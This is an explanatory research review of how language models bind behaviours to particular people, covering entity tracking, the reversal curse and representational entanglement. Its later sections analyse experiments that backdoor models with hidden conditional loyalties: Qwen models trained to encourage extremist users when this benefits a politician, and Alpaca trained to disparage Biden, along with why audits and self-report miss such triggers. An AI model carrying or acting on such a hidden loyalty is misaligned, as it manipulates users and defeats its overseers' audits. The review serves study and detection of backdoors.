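Links can also change partway through a text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told models what was in each of several boxes, then that two boxes had swapped contents. The models kept the original links when they read about the swap, and worked out its effect mainly when answering a question that depended on it. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the whole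 model.

Suppose Ruiz is proposing the budget early in the minutes, and Okafor later takes it over. If models treat sponsors as they treat boxes, the hidden states at the earlier passage will still link the budget to Ruiz. A behaviour that depended on those hidden states would keep favouring the budget, even if the model correctly named Okafor when asked who the sponsor was.

### What fine-tuning does to the machinery

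Fine-tuning could in principle replace these mechanisms with new ones. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* by comparing Llama 7B with three models fine-tuned from it. The task was to name the object in one of seven boxes, so guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time.

The researchers first identified a circuit in Llama 7B, a small set of components that can do the task without the others. It had 72 attention heads in four groups. Two of the groups found the position of the right object and passed it to another group, which used it to fetch the object. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

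| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, with all weights adjustable | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit was still present in every model, and arithmetic training improved it. It did not account for all of the arithmetic models' improvement, so Prakash and colleagues searched each of the two models for its own circuit. Each circuit had 175 heads, including roughly the original 72, and the additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones.

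To locate the improvement, the researchers copied the output of individual attention heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama 7B while both models processed the same prompt. Copying the output of the heads that retrieve the object was enough to raise Llama 7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. This means fine-tuning left the two models' hidden states similar enough for one model to use the other's.

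Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened and added to an existing circuit rather than building a different one. Ravulapalli and Chadha's results also suggest this. OLMo 2, the only model they measured at successive stages of fine-tuning, had a limit of 16 pairs at every stage.

Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models. Arithmetic training made those models better at tracking objects, whereas training on Ruiz's budgets would teach a model to do something new with the information it tracks. Their experiments make it likely that the tracking mechanism would survive such training, but they don't show that the new behaviour would use it.

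### Attaching a behaviour to Ruiz and not to a place in the text

If a model can already tell whether Ruiz is proposing or opposing something, fine-tuning only has to connect the praise to that information. But the model also has other kinds of information, including the order in which people are mentioned. If every training text begins with Ruiz proposing a budget and then reports Okafor's objections, a rule based on "the first councillor mentioned" fits the examples as well as one based on "Ruiz".

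The next table shows when a model would praise the budget under each of four possible conditions. All four fit the sentence in the first column, which stands for the training examples.

| Condition for praise | Ruiz proposes the budget and Okafor opposes it | Okafor proposes the budget and Ruiz opposes it | Okafor opposes the budget that Ruiz proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer is the first person mentioned | Praise | Praise | No praise |
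| Ruiz is mentioned | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| Ruiz is the first person mentioned | Praise | No praise | No praise |
| Ruiz is the proposer | Praise | No praise | Praise |

The second sentence is the usual role swap, and it doesn't separate the last two conditions, but the third sentence does. A trainer who used the second sentence as a contrast example could still end up with a model that favours Ruiz only when Ruiz comes first, and a tester who relied on it would not notice.

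Whether a behaviour follows order or identity may depend on which layers' information it uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in layers 16 to 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the last word's hidden state contains the information needed to find the answer, and soon after those layers it contains the answer. A behaviour that used only the positional part of the earlier information would follow a place in the text, while one triggered after the model had retrieved the name could depend on "Ruiz". None of these experiments involved training such a behaviour, so they don't show which is more likely.

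The training texts probably make a difference. Position is most reliable in short lists, so texts with only two councillors make it especially easy for the model to learn Ruiz's position instead of Ruiz's name. Texts that mention Ruiz at different points among many councillors would make order a poor guide.

Varied examples matter for roles too, as Li and Webb (2026) show in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They trained small networks from scratch to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, where any token could stand for A or B. They then swapped the networks' internal representations of the two roles and measured how often the answer changed to the one that fitted the other pattern. It changed 98 per cent of the time when every token had appeared in both roles during training, and close to zero per cent when each token had appeared in only one.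 The networks trained with each token in one role still did well on new examples like those in training, because they had learned which tokens went with which role. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, these networks failed when the researchers reversed the roles, though networks with larger vocabularies succeeded.

Examples in which Ruiz always proposes have the same flaw. A pretrained language model has an advantage over Li and Webb's networks because its pretraining text describes many people in many roles, so a few hundred one-sided examples should not erase its representation of the proposer role. But nothing in those examples would lead the model to connect the praise to that role.

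A behaviour that depends on the word "Ruiz" is tied to a name rather than a person. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that correctly chose to send an email but sent it to the wrong Alex. Agents built on every model family tested sometimes acted on the wrong person or item, although none picked the wrong tool. If two people called Ruiz appear in the minutes, the model can't tell from the name alone which one to favour. It would need another fact about the right one, such as the ward that Ruiz represents, and if the minutes don't mention the ward, that fact has to come from the model's weights.

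## The reversal curse: binding facts to one individual in the weights

A model that has stored a fact about someone in its weights may be able to retrieve it in only one direction, from name to description or from description to name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each group had 30 facts, and the model saw every fact in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

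When the training texts put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of questions containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1 per cent of questions containing the name. When the texts put the name first, it gave the right description for 50 per cent of questions containing the name, but the right name for none of the questions containing the description. In tests on these name-first facts, the model did not assign the correct name a higher probability than a random one. Models could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so they did not lack a general ability to reverse statements.

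The order of an instruction mattered too. Llama 1 models were trained on texts that told them to answer a certain question with a certain answer. They gave that answer more than 80 per cent of the time when the texts put the question first, but less than 7 per cent of the time when the texts put the answer first.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

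Later models do much better on facts from pretraining. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 had stored, it could recall 82.9 per cent in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. But the training data may well contain many of these facts in both orders.

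Facts that a model learns only in fine-tuning are a harder test and a closer parallel to the Ruiz model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on ordinary next-token prediction. The model scored close to zero on reversing new facts, even though the training data gave many other facts in both directions.

### One individual, two representations

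Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to a failure of binding. Binding here means keeping together everything the weights store about one individual. It lasts longer than the links a model makes within a prompt.

Suppose a model trains on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". Its lower layers combine the tokens "Tom" and "Smith" into a representation of Tom Smith, and its upper layers prepare "Mary Stone" as the words to predict. To complete "Mary Stone's husband is", the model has to start from a representation of Mary Stone built from her name in the input. If nothing connects this representation to the one it used when predicting her name, the model can't use the fact to complete the sentence. Wang and Sun call this lack of connection *inconsistency*.

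A control experiment without names tested whether transformers can learn reversal at all. Each individual and each relation had its own single vector, so the network never had to build a representation of a person from tokens. The training data contained both directions of every fact about one group of individuals, but only one direction of each fact about another group. The network then had to supply the missing directions.

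Ordinary transformers with between 1 and 18 layers achieved a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.81 to 0.98. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's place in the network's ranking, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Wang and Sun report each network's best score on the test questions during training, which slightly inflates the results. But when the individuals had two-token names, ordinary transformers got every reversed question wrong.

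So the architecture can learn reversal, but something about working from names prevents it. The control can't show that inconsistency is the only reason, because removing the names also removes a second problem, which Wang and Sun call *entanglement*.

### Why training on one individual moves another

When a model reads a name, some of the hidden units in a layer become active. Let αᵢ be the activity of unit *i* for the name of individual *a*, and βᵢ its activity for the name of individual *b*. Each unit has a vector vᵢ, stored in the weights, which it contributes in proportion to its activity. The layer therefore represents the two individuals as

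a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ.

Training can't change *a* directly. It can only change the vectors vᵢ, and *b* may use the same ones. Write g_a for the gradient of the error with respect to *a*, which is the direction in which moving *a* would increase the error fastest, and g_b for the same thing with respect to *b*. The gradient for the vector of unit *i* is then αᵢg_a + βᵢg_b, and a training step subtracts η times this from vᵢ, where η is the learning rate. If the activities stay the same, *a* changes by

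Δa = −η Σ αᵢ(αᵢg_a + βᵢg_b) = −η(|α|²g_a + (α·β)g_b).

The g_a term is the change needed for *a*. The g_b term is a change meant for *b*, and its size depends on α·β, the overlap between the units that the two names activate.

Suppose the overlap is 0.8 of |α|² and a training example concerns only *b*, so that g_a is zero. Then

Δa = −0.8 η|α|²g_b.

If the two names activate their units equally strongly, *b* moves by −η|α|²g_b. So *a* moves 0.8 times as far as *b*, in the same direction, even though the example did not mention *a*.

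Two units are enough to show this. Suppose Chen's name activates them at (1, 0) and Ruiz's at (0.8, 0.6). A training step on Ruiz changes the first unit's vector by 0.8 of a step and the second's by 0.6. The output for Ruiz then moves by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 step, and the output for Chen moves by 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 of a step.

Entanglement changes the vectors for Ruiz and Chen, so it could alter anything the model has stored about Chen, including facts unrelated to budgets. In the tensor-product illustration, by contrast, the vectors stayed fixed, and leakage occurred because the readout responded to both similar vectors.

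The derivation covers a single layer and leaves out the connections that bypass it. It also treats the activities as constant, although training changes them too. Wang and Sun expect the distortions to build up from layer to layer.

### What a different architecture recovers

Wang and Sun then tried to fix each problem separately. For inconsistency, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a vector instead of words. A recognition module turns every name into a vector. A semantic module uses the subject and relation to predict the vector that the recognition module would produce for the object's name. An individual therefore has the same representation whether the network is reading about that individual or predicting the name.

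Every name had two parts, like a first name and a surname, and ten individuals shared each part. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on reversed facts, averaged over three runs.

| Semantic layers for each recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

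The smallest network did about as well as some of those in the control. Performance fell with greater depth and with more individuals sharing each part of a name, as entanglement predicts. With 20 individuals sharing each part, some of the deeper networks scored close to zero. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the first decline, because an 18-layer network in the control did as well as a 1-layer one when both learned from the same number of individuals.

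To reduce the overlap, Wang and Sun widened the network's hidden states from 768 to 1,280 numbers, which helped a little. Replacing part of the recognition module with a memory layer helped far more. A memory layer has a very large number of units, but only a few are active for any one name, so different names rarely share them. The improvement did not come from extra capacity, since the wider recognition module had almost as many parameters. A memory layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which still had the inconsistency problem.

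With both repairs, a network could also combine facts it had stored separately. After learning that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it could often work out that Z is 8, which ordinary transformers could not do.

These repairs depend on the researchers knowing in advance where each individual's name is. The memory layer also assumes that everyone has exactly one name, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that it would hinder learning when there are synonyms. It might stop the model from confusing Ruiz with Chen, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn that "Ruiz" and "the councillor for the harbour ward" are the same person.

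### Other explanations of the curse

Berglund and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that learning "A is B" adjusts the representation of A so that it leads to B, while nothing in the training objective rewards a matching adjustment to B. Coda-Forno and colleagues found strong support for this. Models that learned by filling in hidden words could reverse many facts, but their accuracy fell to zero if training never required them to predict the individual named first.

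The same experiments suggest that reversal is a poor test of binding. In the models that succeeded at reversal, the representations of a fact and its reverse were no closer to each other than those of many pairs of unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored the two as separate entries, so a model can answer in both directions without having a single concept of the individual.

Changing the data can also remove much of the curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy in both directions after training on both orders, and attributes the curse to a left-to-right bias rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*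 (2026) notes that models that can read in both directions still make some reversal errors, so order is probably not the whole explanation.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal curse without using reversed facts or a new architecture. They added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A 1-billion-parameter model then answered up to 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. They attribute this to the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find, but the result also fits Wang and Sun's account, because a model that reads "Alice" and has to predict "Alice" is trained to connect the two representations that inconsistency leaves unconnected.

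Ma and colleagues also prove that a simple one-layer transformer fails at reversal if it trains only on forward facts, even when every individual has a separate vector. This is consistent with Wang and Sun's control, because the networks there also trained on thousands of other facts in both directions. Separate vectors are therefore not enough for reversal, and the training must also include something that favours it.

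Another possibility is that models store the fact in a usable form but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers. They conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions. That seems too strong, because when the right name is among the options, a model can start from that name and use the fact in its original direction.

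Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give better evidence, in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. They taught small models the capitals of invented countries with sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The models could complete such sentences almost perfectly, but almost never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:", which asks for the same fact in the same direction. If a model had previously seen *other* capitals in five different formats, it succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the hidden state just before the answer could also restore the missing fact. Some apparent reversal failures might therefore be failures to recognise an unfamiliar request.

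Some reversed questions are also invalid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the halves of a statement does not always give a true inverse. If the harbour ward has only one councillor, "Ruiz represents the harbour ward" can be reversed to identify Ruiz, but "Ruiz is a councillor" can't, because a text that mentions a councillor could mean someone else.

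These explanations are compatible. The training objective is the simplest explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning fails, and Wang and Sun's experiments give good evidence that overlapping names make reversal harder still. But Wang and Sun trained small networks from scratch on artificial names, so we don't know how much entanglement contributes to the curse in large language models.

### Prediction: training on Ruiz also shifts other councillors

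If entanglement works in large models as it does in the derivation, fine-tuning on Ruiz should also shift the model's representations of councillors whose names or descriptions activate the same units. These councillors could share Ruiz's first name or have a similar career. No experiment described so far tests this for a trained preference, but two studies of facts are relevant.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that teaching models new facts made them forget about 15 per cent of the facts they had known. To find the cause, they varied the names in the new facts. After learning many facts such as that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the city-like names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The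 forgetting therefore depended on how much the new names resembled familiar ones, as entanglement predicts. This shows that learning about one thing can disturb what a model knows about another, but it does not show that a preference would transfer.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, did find transfer. They fine-tuned models to associate places with arbitrary animals, using the same animal for every place on a continent. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris and other European places could give "crab" for Munich, which was not in the training data. Across 70 relations of this kind, transfer was strongest where a linear classifier could already predict the shared attribute from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The correlation between the two was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models.

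Party membership could play the same role as the continent. If a model's hidden states clearly show who belongs to which party, praise for several members may spread to the rest. There is less reason to expect praise for Ruiz alone to spread, because the training data paired every animal with at least four places.

Contrast examples about Chen should keep Chen's representation from shifting. But as with the readout in the tensor-product illustration, they could increase the shift for a councillor who resembles Ruiz in ways that Chen does not.

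A tester could separate the effects of names and parties by inventing some councillors who share only part of Ruiz's name and others who share only Ruiz's party. If the behaviour leaked to the councillors with similar names, that would point to entanglement between names. Experiments on models trained to favour one politician measure leakage to similar politicians directly.

### Prediction: the praise may disappear when the text does not name Ruiz

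A model that learned to praise budgets from texts that name Ruiz may not do so for "the councillor for the harbour ward". It would have to connect the description to Ruiz, and then Ruiz to the praise. The first step may fail because of the reversal curse if the model has only read the fact with the name first, as in "Ruiz represents the harbour ward".

A model that can recall two facts separately may still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models could recall the individual facts, but they did no better than chance at naming the birthplace of someone's spouse without writing out any reasoning. They did much better when they could reason in writing, when both facts had appeared in the same training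 document, or when one of the facts came from pretraining.

If a trained preference behaves like a fine-tuned fact, the praise is more likely to appear when the model learned about Ruiz's ward in pretraining than when it learned about it from separate fine-tuning texts. Experiments with invented councillors could then underestimate how far a loyalty to a well-known politician extends. Tests that require models to identify a principal from biographical details provide more direct evidence on this.

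A tester who finds no praise can add "Ruiz represents the harbour ward" to the prompt, since models can reverse facts stated there. If the praise then appears, the missing link may have been the problem. But the added sentence also names Ruiz, and the name alone could trigger an identity association. The tester therefore needs a second version in which Ruiz represents a different ward and someone else proposes the budget.

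The direction of learning also limits what an auditor can find out by asking the model. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to Ruiz with praise, whereas answering "Which councillor do you favour?" requires it to start from the praise and recall Ruiz. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports that models with a hidden conditional behaviour often cannot name the condition that triggers it, and attributes this to the reversal curse. A model that fails to name Ruiz may therefore still favour Ruiz's budgets.

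## Models trained to favour one politician

The predictions about Ruiz's colleagues can be compared with tests that Lamerton and Roger published in May 2026. They had fine-tuned models to favour a real politician, whom they call A. The models were three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each one to encourage a user who expressed extreme views if acting on those views would benefit A, and to answer like an ordinary assistant in every other conversation.

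The condition has three parts: the politician is A, A is the one who benefits, and the user's views are extreme. A is therefore the filler of the "beneficiary" role. The training data included contrast examples, some about other politicians and some about A with another part of the condition missing. To find out what these examples contributed, Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without them.

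Each model was tested on 500 conversations. Of these, 200 met the whole condition, 200 were about A but lacked another part of it, and 100 featured an extreme supporter of one of eight other politicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any reply in each conversation showed the trained behaviour.

| Model | Whole condition met | About A, another part missing | Another politician |
|---|---|---|---|
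| 1.5B, with contrast examples | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| 7B, with contrast examples | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32B, with contrast examples | 70% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 7B, without contrast examples | 77% | 22% | 19% |

Principal selectivity was therefore 99 to 100 per cent with contrast examples and 81 per cent without them. Size made almost no difference.

A tester who looked only at cases that met the whole condition would have rated the last model the best of the four. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) warn against this mistake in *How to train your model organism*, because a model can score highly on such cases by giving the trained output whether or not the condition holds. They recommend also testing prompts without the condition. In their own medical tests, the two sets of case descriptions differ only in a feature such as the patient's gender. Lamerton and Roger do not describe their conversations about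 other politicians as copies of the conversations about A with the name changed, so some of the difference between the columns could come from other features of the conversations.

### Swapping the politician

The 100 conversations about other politicians are a version of the principal-swap test. The 19 errors that the model trained without contrast examples made were very unevenly distributed. The last column of the table gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result.

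| Politician | Conversations | Behaviour appeared | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 17 | 9 | 53% | 31–74% |
| B2 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5–70% |
| B3 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 6–55% |
| B4 | 16 | 3 | 19% | 7–43% |
| B5 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 3–56% |
| B6 | 23 | 2 | 9% | 2–27% |
| B7 | 14 | 1 | 7% | 1–31% |
| B8 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% |

Lamerton and Roger report that the behaviour leaked most to politicians who were politically close to A, and little or not at all to more distant ones. They conclude that the model learned a loyalty to the category of politicians who resemble A.

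There is good evidence that B1 differs from the rest. If the 19 errors had fallen at random among the 100 conversations, B1 would have received nine or more of them about once in 2,000 tries. That is still unlikely after accounting for B1 being picked as the highest of eight. The evidence for a smooth decline from B2 to B8 is much weaker, because chance would often produce differences this large. The table would look much the same if the model had confused A with one close ally and had a low error rate for everyone else.

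Lamerton and Roger also give no separate measure of how similar each politician is to A. They keep the names secret, for good reason, and the table ranks the politicians only by error rate. Readers therefore can't check that B1 is the most similar to A and B8 the least similar.

The judge made mistakes too. Lamerton and Roger labelled 50 conversations by hand and agreed with the judge on 45. In the other five, the judge had reported the behaviour but they saw none. Three of those five were among the ten hand-labelled conversations about other politicians in which the judge had reported the behaviour. If the judge was wrong equally often in the rest, the true number of conversations about other politicians with the behaviour is nearer 13 than 19. Ten conversations are too few for a precise estimate, and anything from about 8 to 17 would be compatible with them. When the whole condition held,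 the hand labels confirmed 12 of the judge's 14 reports, so the activation rate of about 70 per cent may be closer to 60.

Entangled updates would produce a gradient of this kind. Research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget selected facts, offers a parallel. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning does the most damage to other material whose representations lie close to those of the forgotten facts. Measuring these distances, as that study did, would be a useful addition to the experiment on politicians.

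The errors could also have little to do with political similarity, since the model may have become more likely to encourage extremists whoever they supported. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on misaligned behaviour produces a broad tendency by default, even when a narrower one would fit the examples. A broad tendency could explain some of the errors, but not why B1 had so many while B7 and B8 had one between them in 25 conversations.

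Results for the original 7-billion-parameter model on the same 100 conversations would help measure the leakage, but the published comparison covers only the fine-tuned models. If the original model already encouraged a few of these users, the leakage is smaller than 19 per cent, or even than 13 per cent.

### An older model that kept to its target

A behaviour trained without contrast examples does not always spread to similar politicians. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes a small model, Alpaca 7B, trained to speak negatively about Joe Biden, and another trained to speak negatively about OpenAI. The researchers tested both on related topics, with about 200 prompts for each, and used a separate model to measure how similar the topics were.

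| Trained target | Topic of the test | Similarity to target | Negative replies, ordinary model | Negative replies, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Joe Biden | 100% | 0% | 44.5% |
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 90.0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 89.1% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 100% | 6.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 86.7% | 6.2% | 11.5% |

Harris was Biden's vice-president and belongs to the same party, yet the behaviour barely extended to her. DeepMind was affected more, but its increase was less than a tenth of OpenAI's. The researchers had not deliberately added neutral examples about Harris or DeepMind, though they mention this as an option.

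The rest of the training data may partly explain the difference. Alpaca learned the behaviour alongside many ordinary instructions and answers, which may have acted as loose contrast examples by showing the model how to discuss everything else. Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model was trained on no examples of how to answer an extremist who supported someone else. The behaviours also differ. Speaking badly of Biden requires a change of tone on one subject, whereas encouraging an extremist requires removing a refusal that the model would normally apply to everyone. Weakening that refusal for A's supporters may also weaken it for other people's supporters.

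The Alpaca result supports an association with Biden rather than with his party. It does not show whether the behaviour is tied to Biden himself or to whoever fills his role, because every test changed the topic without changing what Biden was doing.

### For A or against A

Lamerton and Roger's experiment did include a change of role, from beneficiary to target. In 100 of the test conversations, the user held extreme views against A. In another 100 about A, the user's views were not extreme. The next table gives the results for the model trained without contrast examples. Each row after the first leaves out one part of the condition.

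| Test conversation | What is missing | Behaviour appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme views in A's favour | Nothing | 154 of 200 (77%) |
| Extreme views against A | A's role as beneficiary | 39 of 100 (39%) |
| Extreme views in another politician's favour | A | 19 of 100 (19%) |
| No extreme views | Extremity | 5 of 100 (5%) |

The 39 errors are the kind that an identity association would produce. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model learned to respond to extreme content *about* A, when it was meant to respond to extreme content that *benefits* A. The learned condition is met whenever extreme content and A are both present.

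However, a pure conjunction would give the same rate for and against A, and the actual rate fell by about half. The role, or something that went along with it, such as the user's tone when writing about A, therefore had some influence on the behaviour. The model combines a partial category association, a partial identity association and some sensitivity to the role, so it does not match any single row of the table of four hypotheses.

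The judge's reports are more trustworthy here than for the other politicians. Hand labels covered six of the reports from conversations about A where another part of the condition was missing, and confirmed all six. That is a small sample, but it gives no reason to reduce the 39, while the 19 does need reducing.

However, the test included no conversations with users who held extreme views against another politician. If the model had also encouraged those users 39 per cent of the time, the errors would come from a general readiness to encourage hostility, not from A's presence. If the rate were close to zero, A's presence would be the better explanation. The test needs to include extreme views both for and against A, and both for and against someone else.

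The count also does not show whether the model encouraged the user to help A or to act against A in those 39 conversations. Steering the user towards helping A would suggest something closer to a goal, whereas encouraging action against A would mean that the behaviour depended on A's presence but worked against A's interests. The judge's instructions mention replies that encourage actions benefiting someone other than A but do not specify how to score them, so some may have counted as errors and others not. The same problem affects the conversations about other politicians, where a judge looking for loyalty to A might pass over encouragement that benefits B1.

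With contrast examples, the role errors almost disappeared. The 7-billion-parameter model made three errors in the 200 conversations that were about A but lacked another part of the condition. Even if all three occurred in the 100 conversations directed against A, its error rate there fell from 39 per cent to 3 per cent. By the same calculation, the rate was at most 4 per cent for the smallest model and 5 per cent for the largest.

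This rules out a simple identity association in those models, but a cue other than the role could produce the same result. People usually write warmly about a politician they want to help and with hostility about one they want to harm. A model could pass by detecting whether the user likes A, without assessing whether A would benefit. In the council case, a tester could check which cue the model uses by including a resident who admires Ruiz but wants Ruiz's budget to fail, and another who dislikes Ruiz but wants it to pass.

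Correct answers also don't show whether a model has a role-filler condition or a goal of serving A. Both kinds of model refuse to encourage A's enemies, the first because it behaves like an ordinary assistant and the second because encouraging them would hurt A. Lamerton and Roger did not try to reassign the behaviour to a new politician, which would be a better test for a goal.

### One politician, or everyone except eight

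The models' near-perfect selectivity for their principal is the strongest evidence so far that fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to one person. For B1 alone, errors fell from 9 in 17 conversations to none in 17 when the training included contrast examples. With so few conversations, B1's true error rate could still be as high as about 18 per cent, but the improvement is far too large to attribute to chance.

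How much it proves depends on whether the model had already seen these politicians in its contrast examples. Lamerton and Roger made the test conversations different from the training conversations in several ways. They used new kinds of users, new writing styles and new patterns of escalation, and a different model, Grok 4, wrote the text. Their list of what they held out does not include the politicians. If the eight also appeared in the contrast examples, two very different rules would score 100 per cent:

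- encourage extreme supporters of A and nobody else
- encourage extreme supporters of any politician like A, except B1 to B8.

The second rule associates the behaviour with a category and adds a list of exceptions. It would fail for a ninth politician who resembled A, and the test would not show this. The linear readout in the tensor-product illustration behaved this way after the correction for Chen.

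There is a reasonable case for the first rule, because one name is less to learn than eight exceptions, and the benefit of treating politicians separately shrinks as the contrast examples cover more of them. But training does not always find the shortest rule, and a linear readout can handle all eight exceptions by cancelling the features those people share with A, without storing each exception separately.

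A direct test would be to leave B1 out of the contrast examples, train the model on the other seven and measure the errors for B1. Repeating this for each of the eight would show whether the correction generalises to people left out of the contrast examples. Testing the model on invented politicians with a party and career like A's would serve the same purpose.

Lamerton and Roger also questioned the 7-billion-parameter model about A and four alternative politicians, using prompts that disclosed the condition. Signs of the loyalty appeared in 18 per cent of the replies about A, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for each of the others. This supports a preference for A, but there were only 50 replies for each politician, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. It is also still unclear which politicians appeared in the model's training data.

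Lamerton and Roger's shorter online post about the project gives another reason for caution, because it reports results on conversations drawn from the same distribution as the training data. However, the post may describe earlier versions of the models.

| Model | Whole condition met: post | Whole condition met: paper | Principal selectivity: post | Principal selectivity: paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
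| 1.5B, with contrast examples | 85% | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 7B, with contrast examples | 93% | 69.5% | 94% | 100% |
| 32B, with contrast examples | 87% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B, without contrast examples | 91% | 77% | 82% | 81% |

The two smaller models with contrast examples were less selective on the more familiar conversations, where the behaviour was also more frequent. One explanation is that familiar conversations bring out the behaviour more strongly for both the right politician and the wrong one. Some of the selectivity in the paper would then reflect a weaker behaviour instead of a more exact condition. For the model without contrast examples, the error rate on the other parts of the condition varied even more, from 74 per cent in the post to 22 per cent in the paper, so the 39 per cent for conversations against A may depend heavily on how the test is written.

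The model may also have a looser internal association that doesn't show in its outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that inputs that meet only half of a trained condition can still stand out internally, even after training on near misses.

### Less reliable in new conversations

A behaviour tied to A should appear whenever the condition holds, however the conversation began. Lamerton and Roger tested this with Petri, an automated auditing tool in which another model plays the user and responds to each reply. They gave Petri both the principal and the condition, and labelled the resulting conversations by hand. The behaviour appeared in 50 per cent of conversations with the 7-billion-parameter model and 40 per cent with the other two sizes, compared with about 70 per cent in the main test. It appeared in 70 per cent of conversations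 with the model without contrast examples.

Each figure comes from only 20 conversations. Before it was trained to favour A, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave replies that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, so the 40 per cent after training is poor evidence of loyalty. It may reflect a small model's general tendency to go along with the user, which the contrast examples had reduced.

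Lamerton and Roger suggest three reasons why the behaviour transferred imperfectly: the models were small, the synthetic training conversations were not good enough, and the contrast examples weakened the behaviour. The results give little support to the first, since the largest model did no better than the smallest. The third is consistent with the higher rate in the model trained without contrast examples. The tensor-product illustration suggests a possible mechanism, because a readout that separates similar people more sharply is also more sensitive to noise, and an unfamiliar style of conversation could act as noise. But with only 20 conversations for each model, the difference between 50 and 70 per cent could easily be chance.

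In the audits more generally, Lamerton and Roger found that detection improved when the auditor already knew the principal but remained low overall.

### The fixed-phrase control

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a much simpler conditional behaviour. Whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input, the model had to reply with a fixed sentence expressing love for A. It learned this abruptly, and after fewer than 1,000 examples it was responding to the phrase every time.

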